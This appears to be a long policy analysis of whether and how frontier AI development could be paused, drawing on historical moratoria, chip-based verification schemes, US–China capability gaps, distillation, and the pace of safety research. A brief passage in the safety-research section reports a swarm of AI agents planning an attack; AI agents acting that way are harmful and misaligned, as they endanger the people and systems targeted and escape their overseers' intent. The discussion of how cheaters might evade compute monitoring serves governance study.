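The 1975 Asilomar conference ended the pause on most recombinant DNA experiments but attached conditions. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, from laboratory coats and a ban on eating to air locks and compulsory showers. It still deferred the most dangerous work, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. It also reported that researchers could build weakened bacteria that would struggle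 to survive outside a laboratory, which could make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, write that every institution with NIH funding had to comply and that private companies did so voluntarily. Officials later relaxed the rules because the early fears appear to have been greatly overstated.

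The restraint weakened once the research had commercial value. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. The inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had signed the July appeal, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, finds little evidence of effective regulation in the commercial races that followed. In 1977 a team in San Francisco broke the NIH rules by cloning the rat insulin gene with carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. A Harvard team took its work on human insulin to a high-containment laboratory in England to comply with the rules. Genentech beat the Harvard team with synthetic DNA, which faced lighter rules.

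The US government later used its funding to pause some gain-of-function research, which makes a virus more contagious or deadly to learn how it might evolve. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the government stopped new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. Grant officers reviewed projects to check compliance. The pause did not bind foreign or privately funded laboratories. It ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for these grants. People still dispute whether American-funded experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan met the pause's definition of gain-of-function research.

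Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA, and later generations inherit the change. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to proceed before researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui went ahead anyway, and in November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. No monitoring system had detected his work beforehand. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made the practice a crime.

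One scientist went ahead despite the summit's declaration, but his breach didn't start a race. By the end of 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed any births beyond the three children from his experiment. Few parents need the technology, because most couples at risk of passing on a disease can screen their embryos instead. But commercial interest is growing, and in 2025 American start-ups were raising money to research the technology.

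### Weapons that governments went on building

In 1939 a handful of physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway. The United States then started the Manhattan Project because it feared Germany would build an atomic bomb. In November 1944 American investigators captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. Joseph Rotblat left the project the following month, the only scientist known to have done so for reasons of conscience. The project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested their bomb in July.

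Nobody had made an agreement to stop the Manhattan Project. It employed more than 100,000 people and had found a new purpose in the war against Japan, so it continued even after Germany, the original rival, was out of the race. American AI companies might likewise keep racing one another if China fell far behind.

After the war, governments discussed giving up the bomb. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have controlled atomic energy, and the United States would have surrendered its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), one group of researchers concluded from this that rivals will not think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage.

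The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union later stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. The moratorium began in November 1958 and relied on a separate promise from each country. Each monitored the others with seismographs and air samples, which could easily detect a large explosion in the atmosphere. France had made no such promise and tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, a day or two after announcing it would, and the United States followed two weeks later. The Soviet tests that autumn included the largest explosion ever set off.

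The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons for two years and ten months, and the moratorium ended openly. Monitoring could reveal a test, but it could not stop a government from leaving or preparing to leave. Still, the moratorium was not a complete failure. In 1963 the same three countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where detection was easiest, though they continued testing underground.

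The Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest case of secret cheating on a treaty. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people in a weapons programme. Imperiale and Casadevall explain that the convention has no provisions for verification, partly because such programmes are hard to identify. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

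Inspections made a later agreement much more durable. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. *Who Can Say No?* uses the treaty as evidence that rivals can check each other, since each country let the other's inspectors onto its missile sites. The two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles by 1991, and inspections continued for another ten years. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. According to the United States, Russia first tested that missile several years after the inspections ended.

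### What happened after the March 2023 letter

AI has its own precedent in the letter that asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not promise to pause. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini to compete with GPT-4. TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was seeking money to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, and Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download.

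Some signatories also kept developing AI. Emad Mostaque's company, Stability AI, released its first language models within a month of the letter. Musk had registered xAI about two weeks before the letter and announced it in July. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a different statement, which described reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority but listed no specific steps for them to take.

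No company released a model clearly more powerful than GPT-4 during the six months, but this was hardly because companies heeded the call to pause. Such models take many months to build, and Google announced Gemini Ultra in December. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* attributes the continued race to competition between companies, the need to justify spending on training, and China's progress.

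The letter shows that a public appeal could not stop companies whose leaders had not agreed to it. It did not test whether a binding rule would work, because no government imposed one, or whether companies would have paused if each had known that the others would. The biologists of 1974 were in a better position, since several of them did the experiments they wanted to postpone. They also named specific experiments, whereas nobody could tell before training a model whether it would be "more powerful than GPT-4".

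### What separates restraint from failure

| Case | How long restraint lasted | Who had to hold back | Could others see a breach? | Value of going ahead | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Seven months, then guidelines | A small research field | Usually, on publication | Scientific at first, later commercial | Safer experiments |
| Heritable editing | Since 2015, with one known breach | Any well-equipped clinic | Not before a birth | Small so far | Embryo screening |
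| Gain-of-function | Three years | Holders of US grants | Yes, through grant reviews | Mostly scientific | Other virus research |
| Nuclear tests | Two years and ten months | Three governments | Yes, for large tests | Military, very high | Few |
| Soviet biological weapons | Never began | Every member state | No | Military, uncertain | Nuclear weapons |
| Mid-range missiles | 31 years, with a disputed breach | Two governments | Yes, through inspections | Military, moderate | Missiles on submarines and aircraft |
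| Frontier AI | No binding agreement | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Large training runs, probably | Commercial and military, very high | Existing models |

Restraint is easier with few participants, but small numbers aren't enough. Three governments could not sustain the nuclear test moratorium, while almost all of the thousands of fertility clinics have left heritable editing alone because they had little reason to try it. Having a substitute for what is given up also seems to matter a great deal. The superpowers could give up one class of missile because each could still destroy the other with the rest.

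*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) says that arms control works better when there is a clear line between what is allowed and what is not. It also describes early twentieth-century rules on submarines, air-delivered weapons and poison gas, where states wanted mutual restraint but could not maintain it in wartime.

Most of Grace's examples had far smaller stakes than AI. Nobody expected a streptococcus vaccine or an edited embryo to decide which country would dominate the century. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties. This is a good reason to doubt that a scientists' moratorium would work for AI. Nuclear weapons are a fairer comparison, and governments limited them even though they would not give them up. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to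 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine do today. High stakes can also favour restraint if the winner would be in danger too.

Famous cases probably make development look more inevitable than it is, because historians write about technologies that somebody built, such as the bomb, while those that people quietly abandoned leave few records. The cases can also make restraint look more effective than it was, since some technologies may have gone unbuilt because they were too expensive or not very useful. Some apparent successes may also be undiscovered failures. A version of this table made in 1978 could well have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a success. We therefore can't use six cases chosen for their fame to estimate the probability that an AI agreement would hold.

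### How well outsiders could check an AI pause

AI resembles nuclear weapons in its military value but has much greater commercial value. Training a frontier model also takes large quantities of specialised chips, which few companies can make. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that computing power is a good basis for verification because inspectors can measure it and only a few companies have enough of it. Inspectors cannot detect an idea for a better algorithm in the same way.

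*The Closing Window* (2026) describes what governments would need to do to keep the option of restraining AI. They would move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, track chip production so that new chips went only to those centres, and restrict research that would undermine the controls. People could keep using existing models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty on similar lines, with caps on training and inspectors who check that permitted large runs use only approved techniques. It notes that any such treaty must deal with Taiwan, because TSMC, the leading maker of AI chips, is based there.

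*AI Breakout Time* takes the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent. Breakout time is how long a country would need to build what an agreement forbids after deciding to break it. The deal limited Iran's uranium enrichment so that Iran would need about a year, rather than two or three months, to make enough material for a bomb. Inspectors found that Iran kept to the main limits until after the United States withdrew in 2018. The post attributes the deal's collapse to politics rather than to a flaw in its design, but an AI agreement would also have to survive changes of government.

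A pause in AI training also becomes harder to enforce over time, because it does not stop the supply of chips from growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040 while inspectors count chips and audit data centres. As computing power grows, a secret programme needs less time to catch up with the most advanced models from before the pause. In an invented example, the programme needs 500,000 chip-months of training and its government can hide 5 per cent of the country's chips. The training takes ten months if the country has a million chips but two and a half if it has four million, which may be too little time for the other side to notice and respond.

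### Chips that can run models but not train them

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other universities proposed a "hardwired pause". Governments would halt production of chips that can train frontier models but let manufacturers make inference-only chips. Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a question. Training also requires calculating how to change each of the model's internal numbers, or weights, and then changing them. The new chips would restrict the operations needed for this. Some could also have the weights of one approved model built into the silicon.

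The pause could last about ten years. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of the researchers, explained to the science magazine Nautilus how governments might enforce it. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on one German company for their mirrors. Governments would register existing chips, which leave a long trail of sales and tax records, and verify that their owners were not using them for training. As inference-only chips became available, the older ones would go out of use, so the supply of chips that could train a frontier model would shrink during the pause.

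Enforcers would not need to find every hidden computer. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and a cheater would need still more to advance the frontier. Three of the researchers write in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that the cheater would also have to convince the world for a long time that the chips were doing something else. They suggest that internationally governed "scientific preserves" could keep some training-capable chips for declared research.

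The early years would be the hardest to police, because companies would still have their present chips. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* lists three safeguards, and its author would want at least one in place before trusting a check that chips are only doing inference. Operators could prove what more than 95 per cent of a chip's computation was for, wipe its memory every few minutes, or recompute its outputs closely enough to leave almost no room for hidden data. The author knows of no prototype that meets any of these standards. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a simpler stopgap, which is for the government to require companies to use all their compute for inference. That could work within one country, where the state can send in auditors, but a foreign rival would still want proof.

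Designing the new inference chips will take time too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the idea as moderately feasible within one to four years. It warns that engineers could probably convert some existing inference chips to training easily, so designers would have to make the new ones deliberately bad at training. American export controls show how a hardware limit can fail. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) found that Chinese companies were still obtaining banned chips, and that better software let them train leading models on weaker chips that the rules allowed. If China agreed to a pause, those companies would have less reason to look for loopholes, though loopholes would still be technically possible.

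Better software could also shorten the pause. If the computing power needed to match Astra halved every year, a training run that now takes 100,000 chips would take about 100 after ten years, too few for inspectors to find reliably. If it halved every three years, the run would still need about 10,000. Progress might well slow once researchers had few chips to test their ideas on. The three researchers accept that more efficient training would make cheating easier to hide, and they make the length of the pause depend on how efficient training becomes.

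Capabilities could also grow through inference. Models often do better when they spend more computation on each problem, and GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* considers what this means for rules that use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is also inference, because the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. A cheater could run the attempts on inference-only chips and reserve the few training-capable ones for updating the weights. Chips with one model's weights built in would make this much harder, because the weights keep changing during training.

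Chips built to run a single AI model already exist. According to Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference*, analysts doubt that many businesses will want them, since a chip loses its value as soon as its model is out of date. A pause in AI development would mostly solve that problem, because models would stay current for longer. But the pause would create a safety problem if researchers found a dangerous flaw in an approved model, because Taalas can't change the model on a chip that has left the factory.

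If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of a draft treaty, mentions banning all new AI chips as a blunter alternative if governments could not monitor production or prevent smuggling. A ban would leave smugglers fewer chips to divert, but the world would lose the useful work that new chips could do with existing models.

Holliday told Nautilus that the hardest part might be political willingness, which could change quickly if AI caused more disruption. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other has done so. Fithian says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone, which would make it hard for China to cheat on a large enough scale to matter. The gap would also make it hard to persuade Beijing to agree, because a ten-year freeze that kept China behind could look to Beijing much as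 the Baruch Plan looked to Moscow.

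## How large the leads are, and what slowing would do to them

Many people in Washington fear that if the United States slows down, China will shape the future. Anthropic makes this argument in an essay about where AI might stand in 2028, warning that if China catches up or overtakes, authoritarian governments will set the rules for AI and the best models will let them automate repression on a large scale. American restraint would then do more harm than good, because a less careful developer would decide how much care to take. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who put the American lead at only six to nine months and said that "every month counts".

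That conclusion assumes China would maintain its pace if America slowed down. Researchers have measured the lead fairly well, but they have much weaker evidence about how fast China would move without American models to learn from.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score for each model. By that measure, Chinese models since 2023 have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Comparisons between single models are rough. GPT-5.2 scored 152 and DeepSeek-V3.2, released the same month, scored 145, but given the margins of error, the difference could be anywhere from under 2 points to 16.

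Other estimates are similar, including those for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight. Epoch AI estimated that one of them, GLM 5.3, was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. That gap was six to ten months for most of 2025, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports.

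Some measurements make the gap between American and Chinese AI look almost closed. La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis ou Chine* (2026) put it at a few weeks in July 2026, after China's Moonshot released Kimi K3. Moonshot claimed that the model was comparable to the best American ones, but a joint American and British assessment found it closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Chris McGuire in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 per cent in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. That figure compares scores on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, according to The Straits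 Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

Nobody can convert these percentages into months without knowing how long developers take to gain a point. On a test where several models score above 80, the last few points may be very hard to get, and the test may leave out the tasks on which the models differ most. A November comparison in Tom's Hardware is very different. On an index compiled by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, which is 28 per cent lower. American models had improved by then, but Artificial Analysis had also added tests on which Chinese models do badly. The estimates in months are more useful, and most fall between three and eight.

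The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that even those estimates look backwards. They measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. A government deciding whether to slow down needs a forecast of how long China will take to reach today's American level. If China is seven months behind and now progresses half as fast as America did over that stretch, it will need 14 months.

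It's also unclear how much a lead of a few months is worth. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* calls it effectively meaningless for military purposes, because armed forces take years to absorb new AI. That is a good reply to Sacks as long as AI remains a tool that people have to learn to use. But if AI systems began improving themselves quickly, a lead of a few months might mean a large difference in capability.

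### Sixteen times the compute

American companies' lead over Chinese ones is surprisingly short given how many more chips they have. In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk published an analysis of why this is and what it means for a slowdown, drawing on an estimate by the Institute for Progress. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese laboratories, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation lets the Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 of those months.

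A sixteenfold compute advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months. Distillation therefore helps the Chinese laboratories as much as two doublings of their compute would, which is why 80,000 Hours compares it to giving them four times as many chips.

Chinese companies distil on a large scale. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that Anthropic had reported more than 16 million exchanges with its models through over 24,000 accounts, which it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By September Anthropic was reporting more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. These counts come from Anthropic, which has a stake in the issue, and they measure how much Chinese companies copied rather than how much they gained from it.

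The evidence on the gain is thinner. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. That shows how well a weak model can learn from a strong one, but a large model already close to the frontier has less to learn. ChinaTalk calls the evidence behind the 6.5-month estimate useful but scarce, and says other estimates are broadly similar but vary widely. One comes from Saif Khan, who told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. Khan has also written for the Institute for Progress, so his figure may not be independent.

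Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 gives almost exactly the gap that Epoch AI measured, but ChinaTalk gives reasons to doubt both the measured gap and the 6.5 months. It adds about two months to the gap because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. With a true gap of nine months and a 13-month compute advantage, copying of every kind would recover only about four months, yet ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese laboratories gain more than 6.5 months from American work. Both adjustments can be right only if the compute advantage is well over 13 months.

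ChinaTalk gives the higher figure because distillation is only one form of fast following. The datasets and practice tasks that American companies buy at high prices often sell for far less a few months later. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how ideas also spread, as researchers gossip, change employers and reconstruct discoveries from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

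### What a slowdown would cost

ChinaTalk considers two policies. Companies could keep developing as fast as before but hold finished models back for longer, or they could develop more slowly because of limits on their compute or their use of AI in research.

If an American company releases a model as soon as it is finished, then by the institute's figures a Chinese laboratory would match it in 6.5 months by copying, or in 13 months without copying. If the company instead holds the model for six months, the copying starts six months later, so the laboratory catches up 12.5 months after the model is finished, which is still 6.5 months after its release. Holding the model therefore almost doubles the company's lead in finished models without changing its lead in released ones.

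A longer hold would start to shorten the lead in released models, because the Chinese laboratory could match the model on its own after 13 months. If the company waited a year, the Chinese model would appear a month after its own. The result also depends on how much time copying saves. If it saves only two months, a Chinese laboratory could match the model on its own after 8.5 months, and a six-month hold would cut the lead in released models from 6.5 months to 2.5. The hold would still not shorten the lead in development.

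Limits on compute shorten the lead. The table shows the lead that would remain once a cut had taken full effect, assuming Chinese compute stayed the same.

| Compute that American laboratories keep | Advantage over China | Lead without copying | Lead if copying recovers 6.5 months | Lead if copying recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
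| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |

ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would use up a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. The last column fits that conclusion and is more plausible than the column before it, because a follower has less to copy from a leader who is only just ahead. The table also shows that if American companies could prevent copying completely, they could give up three-quarters of their compute and still have today's lead.

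A milder rule would reduce the lead by less. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly stronger model to help develop future ones. Lifland estimates that if this applied to every improvement from January 2027, AI would fully automate AI research about two months later than otherwise, though he is highly uncertain about the figure. Even if China did not slow down at all, a two-month delay would use up less than a third of the present lead. Lifland wants a much longer delay.

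### Whether China needs a leader to follow

Hindustan Times compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who can sometimes go faster than the boat but never overtakes it, and who slows down when the boat does. mtslive's *America First* reaches a similar conclusion about open models, and finds it very plausible that slowing American companies would also slow progress elsewhere.

Several specialists think this exaggerates China's dependence. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that training on frontier models' outputs efficiently gives a new model its first reasoning skills, but denies that it is the main source of Chinese progress. Nathan Lambert agrees in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation can help a laboratory catch up much faster, but he judged its impact very mixed after looking at what the three companies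 in Anthropic's first report had used Claude for. Chinese researchers have also made their own discoveries, particularly in getting more out of each chip. ChinaTalk replies that such methods spread to American companies too, and that laboratories with more compute can run more experiments, so they should find more of them.

American companies are now trying to stop distillation, which tests how much it matters. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, at a possible cost of 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, but it expects distillers to find ways round them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding the reasoning does little to protect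 programming skills, because a model's code and actions remain visible and a laboratory can check copied code by running it. About 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first report came from a MiniMax campaign focused on programming by AI agents.

If the restrictions work, China would fall further behind at first. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months. In the longer run, the restrictions might push Chinese companies to develop their own methods. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models in July 2026. According to a Chinese outlet's paraphrase, quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he reasoned that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it difficult to "truly surpass" the leader. He acknowledged that the ban was making ByteDance fall behind. ByteDance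 can accept that because it earns money elsewhere, but a start-up that needs a competitive model next quarter probably can't.

A follower might also stop needing a leader once its own models are good enough to do AI research. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, warns that Chinese developers are copying successive American models just as AI nears the point where it could speed up its own development. MiniMax already claims that one of its models assisted in its own training. ChinaTalk thinks programming is the area where China has copied most and is closest to the United States, and AI research is mostly programming. But AI that improves itself would still need chips for its experiments, and Chinese researchers suggest that it may also need sophisticated infrastructure that distillers won't have. The possibility that followers stop needing a leader is the most serious weakness in the water-skier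 comparison, because it could happen just when a slowdown would matter most.

### Chips that China buys, smuggles and rents

The calculation about compute also assumes that China's shortage of chips will last. The American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines to China since 2019, and since December 2024 American rules have also banned sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. The United States now produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. It uses only 16 times as much, because Chinese companies get so much American hardware.

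Chinese companies buy some of their computing power legally, including more than a million graphics cards in 2026 that fall just under the legal limits. They also smuggle chips, and in one case smugglers replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand. They get the most computing power by renting, because the rules against selling them the best chips did not stop them from using the same chips in foreign data centres. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and carry it home.

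Enforcement can close some of these routes. When Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. The US Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on renting, and Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company Zhipu had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. If the controls halved Chinese laboratories' compute, the American advantage would double to 32 times. At 3.25 months per doubling, that would make up for what the United States lost by halving its own compute.

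Anthropic argues that closing such loopholes, together with limits on distillation, could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it would benefit from this policy. But the policy also suits people who want to slow down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the lead to gain time for managing risks and to strengthen America's negotiating position, but they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

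Export controls probably can't hold China back indefinitely. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* predicts that they will work for a handful of years, until China develops its own advanced chip manufacturing. Huawei's newest technology for linking chips has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Chinese hardware is catching up despite major production bottlenecks. A slowdown that relied on China's chip shortage would have to happen within those years.

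### The leads between American companies

A careful company has much less room to slow down than the United States does. On the Artificial Analysis index in November, OpenAI, Google and Meta all ranked between Anthropic and the best Chinese model. If Anthropic stopped, its American rivals would pass it first. They don't face the chip shortage that holds China back, and they can hire Anthropic's researchers.

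Nobody outside the companies can tell exactly how large these leads are, because the rankings cover only released models. Leadership also changes quickly. Stanford's index found that American and Chinese models had "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025", and Kimi K3 immediately topped a popular programming leaderboard. A company that leads with one release can't count on leading with the next, which makes it hard to plan a safety programme around being ahead. By Lifland's modelling, Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A company can probably tolerate a delay that short, but safety researchers gain very little time from it.

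A company or country can have the best model without setting the terms on which people use AI. On OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different companies' models, Chinese open-weight models made up under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of use among the most popular models in 2026, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch models, so the figure overstates China's share of the whole market. But American start-ups are building products on Chinese models because these are cheap and open, even though better American models exist.

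### What China has said about slowing down

China's government did not welcome the American executives' appeal in September 2026. Amodei had warned in his essay that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. The Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. He rejected the American framing but did not rule out slowing down. The government had already denounced American "hegemony" in AI that July, while saying it was ready to cooperate with Washington.

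Chinese scholars have objected mainly to the restrictions that would protect an American lead. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted industry technique that American companies have recast as theft. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues in The East is Read's *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that barriers raised in the name of national security could stifle AI development worldwide. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese government has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses the accusations to contain Chinese AI. The restrictions that would let the United States slow down alone may therefore make China less willing to join a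 slowdown. In Armstrong's model, greater enmity offsets the safety gained from a longer lead.

It isn't clear that Beijing is racing towards superintelligence. Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout manufacturing, health care, science and government rather than to achieve AGI. A country with those aims would lose less from a limit on frontier models, if it could keep using existing ones. But Chan also says that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI, and Chinese companies have their own ambitions. In June 2026 Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, predicted that China would have a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos before the end of the year. Mythos had alarmed the White House enough that it began approving frontier models before release, informally, without a law. ChinaTalk's *China's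 Mythos Moment* asks whether the Chinese government would react in the same way to a Chinese model equally good at hacking. Its reaction would be better evidence of whether China will restrain its own companies than any diplomatic statement.

After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to ABC Color's *China acelera en IA y reduce a 3% la distancia* (2026). Both sides also endorsed the term "superintelligence". The channel could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit how fast either develops AI.

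## Whether safety research keeps up when it runs alongside capability research

Staying a few months ahead of a rival makes AI safer only if researchers use those months to solve safety problems. Opponents of a pause say researchers can solve these problems while models keep improving, and many say this is the only way to solve them. Researchers have become much better at removing faults they can measure, partly because AI now does some of the work. But they now find it harder to tell whether the strongest models have other faults.

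### Why researchers want strong models to study

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that safety research should run alongside capability research. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they build it, see what goes wrong and correct it. She argued that a pause would prevent alignment researchers from doing this with anything stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on, so they wrote theory and tested toy systems. She thought most of the theory was useless or misleading, and she expected a pause to bring back those conditions.

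Her point about feedback has held up well. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents planned an attack, and nobody could have studied how such agents do this before they existed. But if development paused now, researchers could still study those agents and would not be limited to older models such as GPT-4.

Safety researchers need access to a model that shows the problem they are studying, and they keep that access if its developer trains nothing stronger for a year. The pause would only keep them from studying faults that first appear in the next model. Safety research therefore needs capabilities to advance eventually, but it doesn't benefit from a new model that arrives before anyone understands the current one, unless the new model can do some of the research itself.

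### What happens when a pause ends

Belrose also argued that a pause would make later progress dangerously sudden. Most proposals at the time would have stopped large training runs without stopping chip development. The computing power that a dollar buys had been doubling about every 2.5 years. At that rate, the same money would buy four times as much after a five-year pause and 16 times as much after ten years. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the extra power immediately, and researchers would face one much stronger model instead of the series of slightly stronger ones they could have learned from without the pause. Lifting the pause gradually would help, but she doubted that governments would manage it well.

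By the same arithmetic, the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have added only 15 per cent. But Belrose's figure covers only the price of computing power, and the number of chips is growing too. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, or roughly fivefold a year. If that continued, even a one-year pause could leave a large overhang.

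A pause in AI development would probably lead chip manufacturers to invest less in new factories and designs, because AI developers are among their largest customers and would order fewer chips. Demand would not collapse, since people would still need chips to run existing models.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examines several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event stopped a technology, its inputs kept improving, and progress then caught up. It finds one partial example. The land speed record made little progress between 1939 and 1963, first because of the Second World War and then because private buyers couldn't get jet engines. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose rapidly for two years without quite returning to the old trend.

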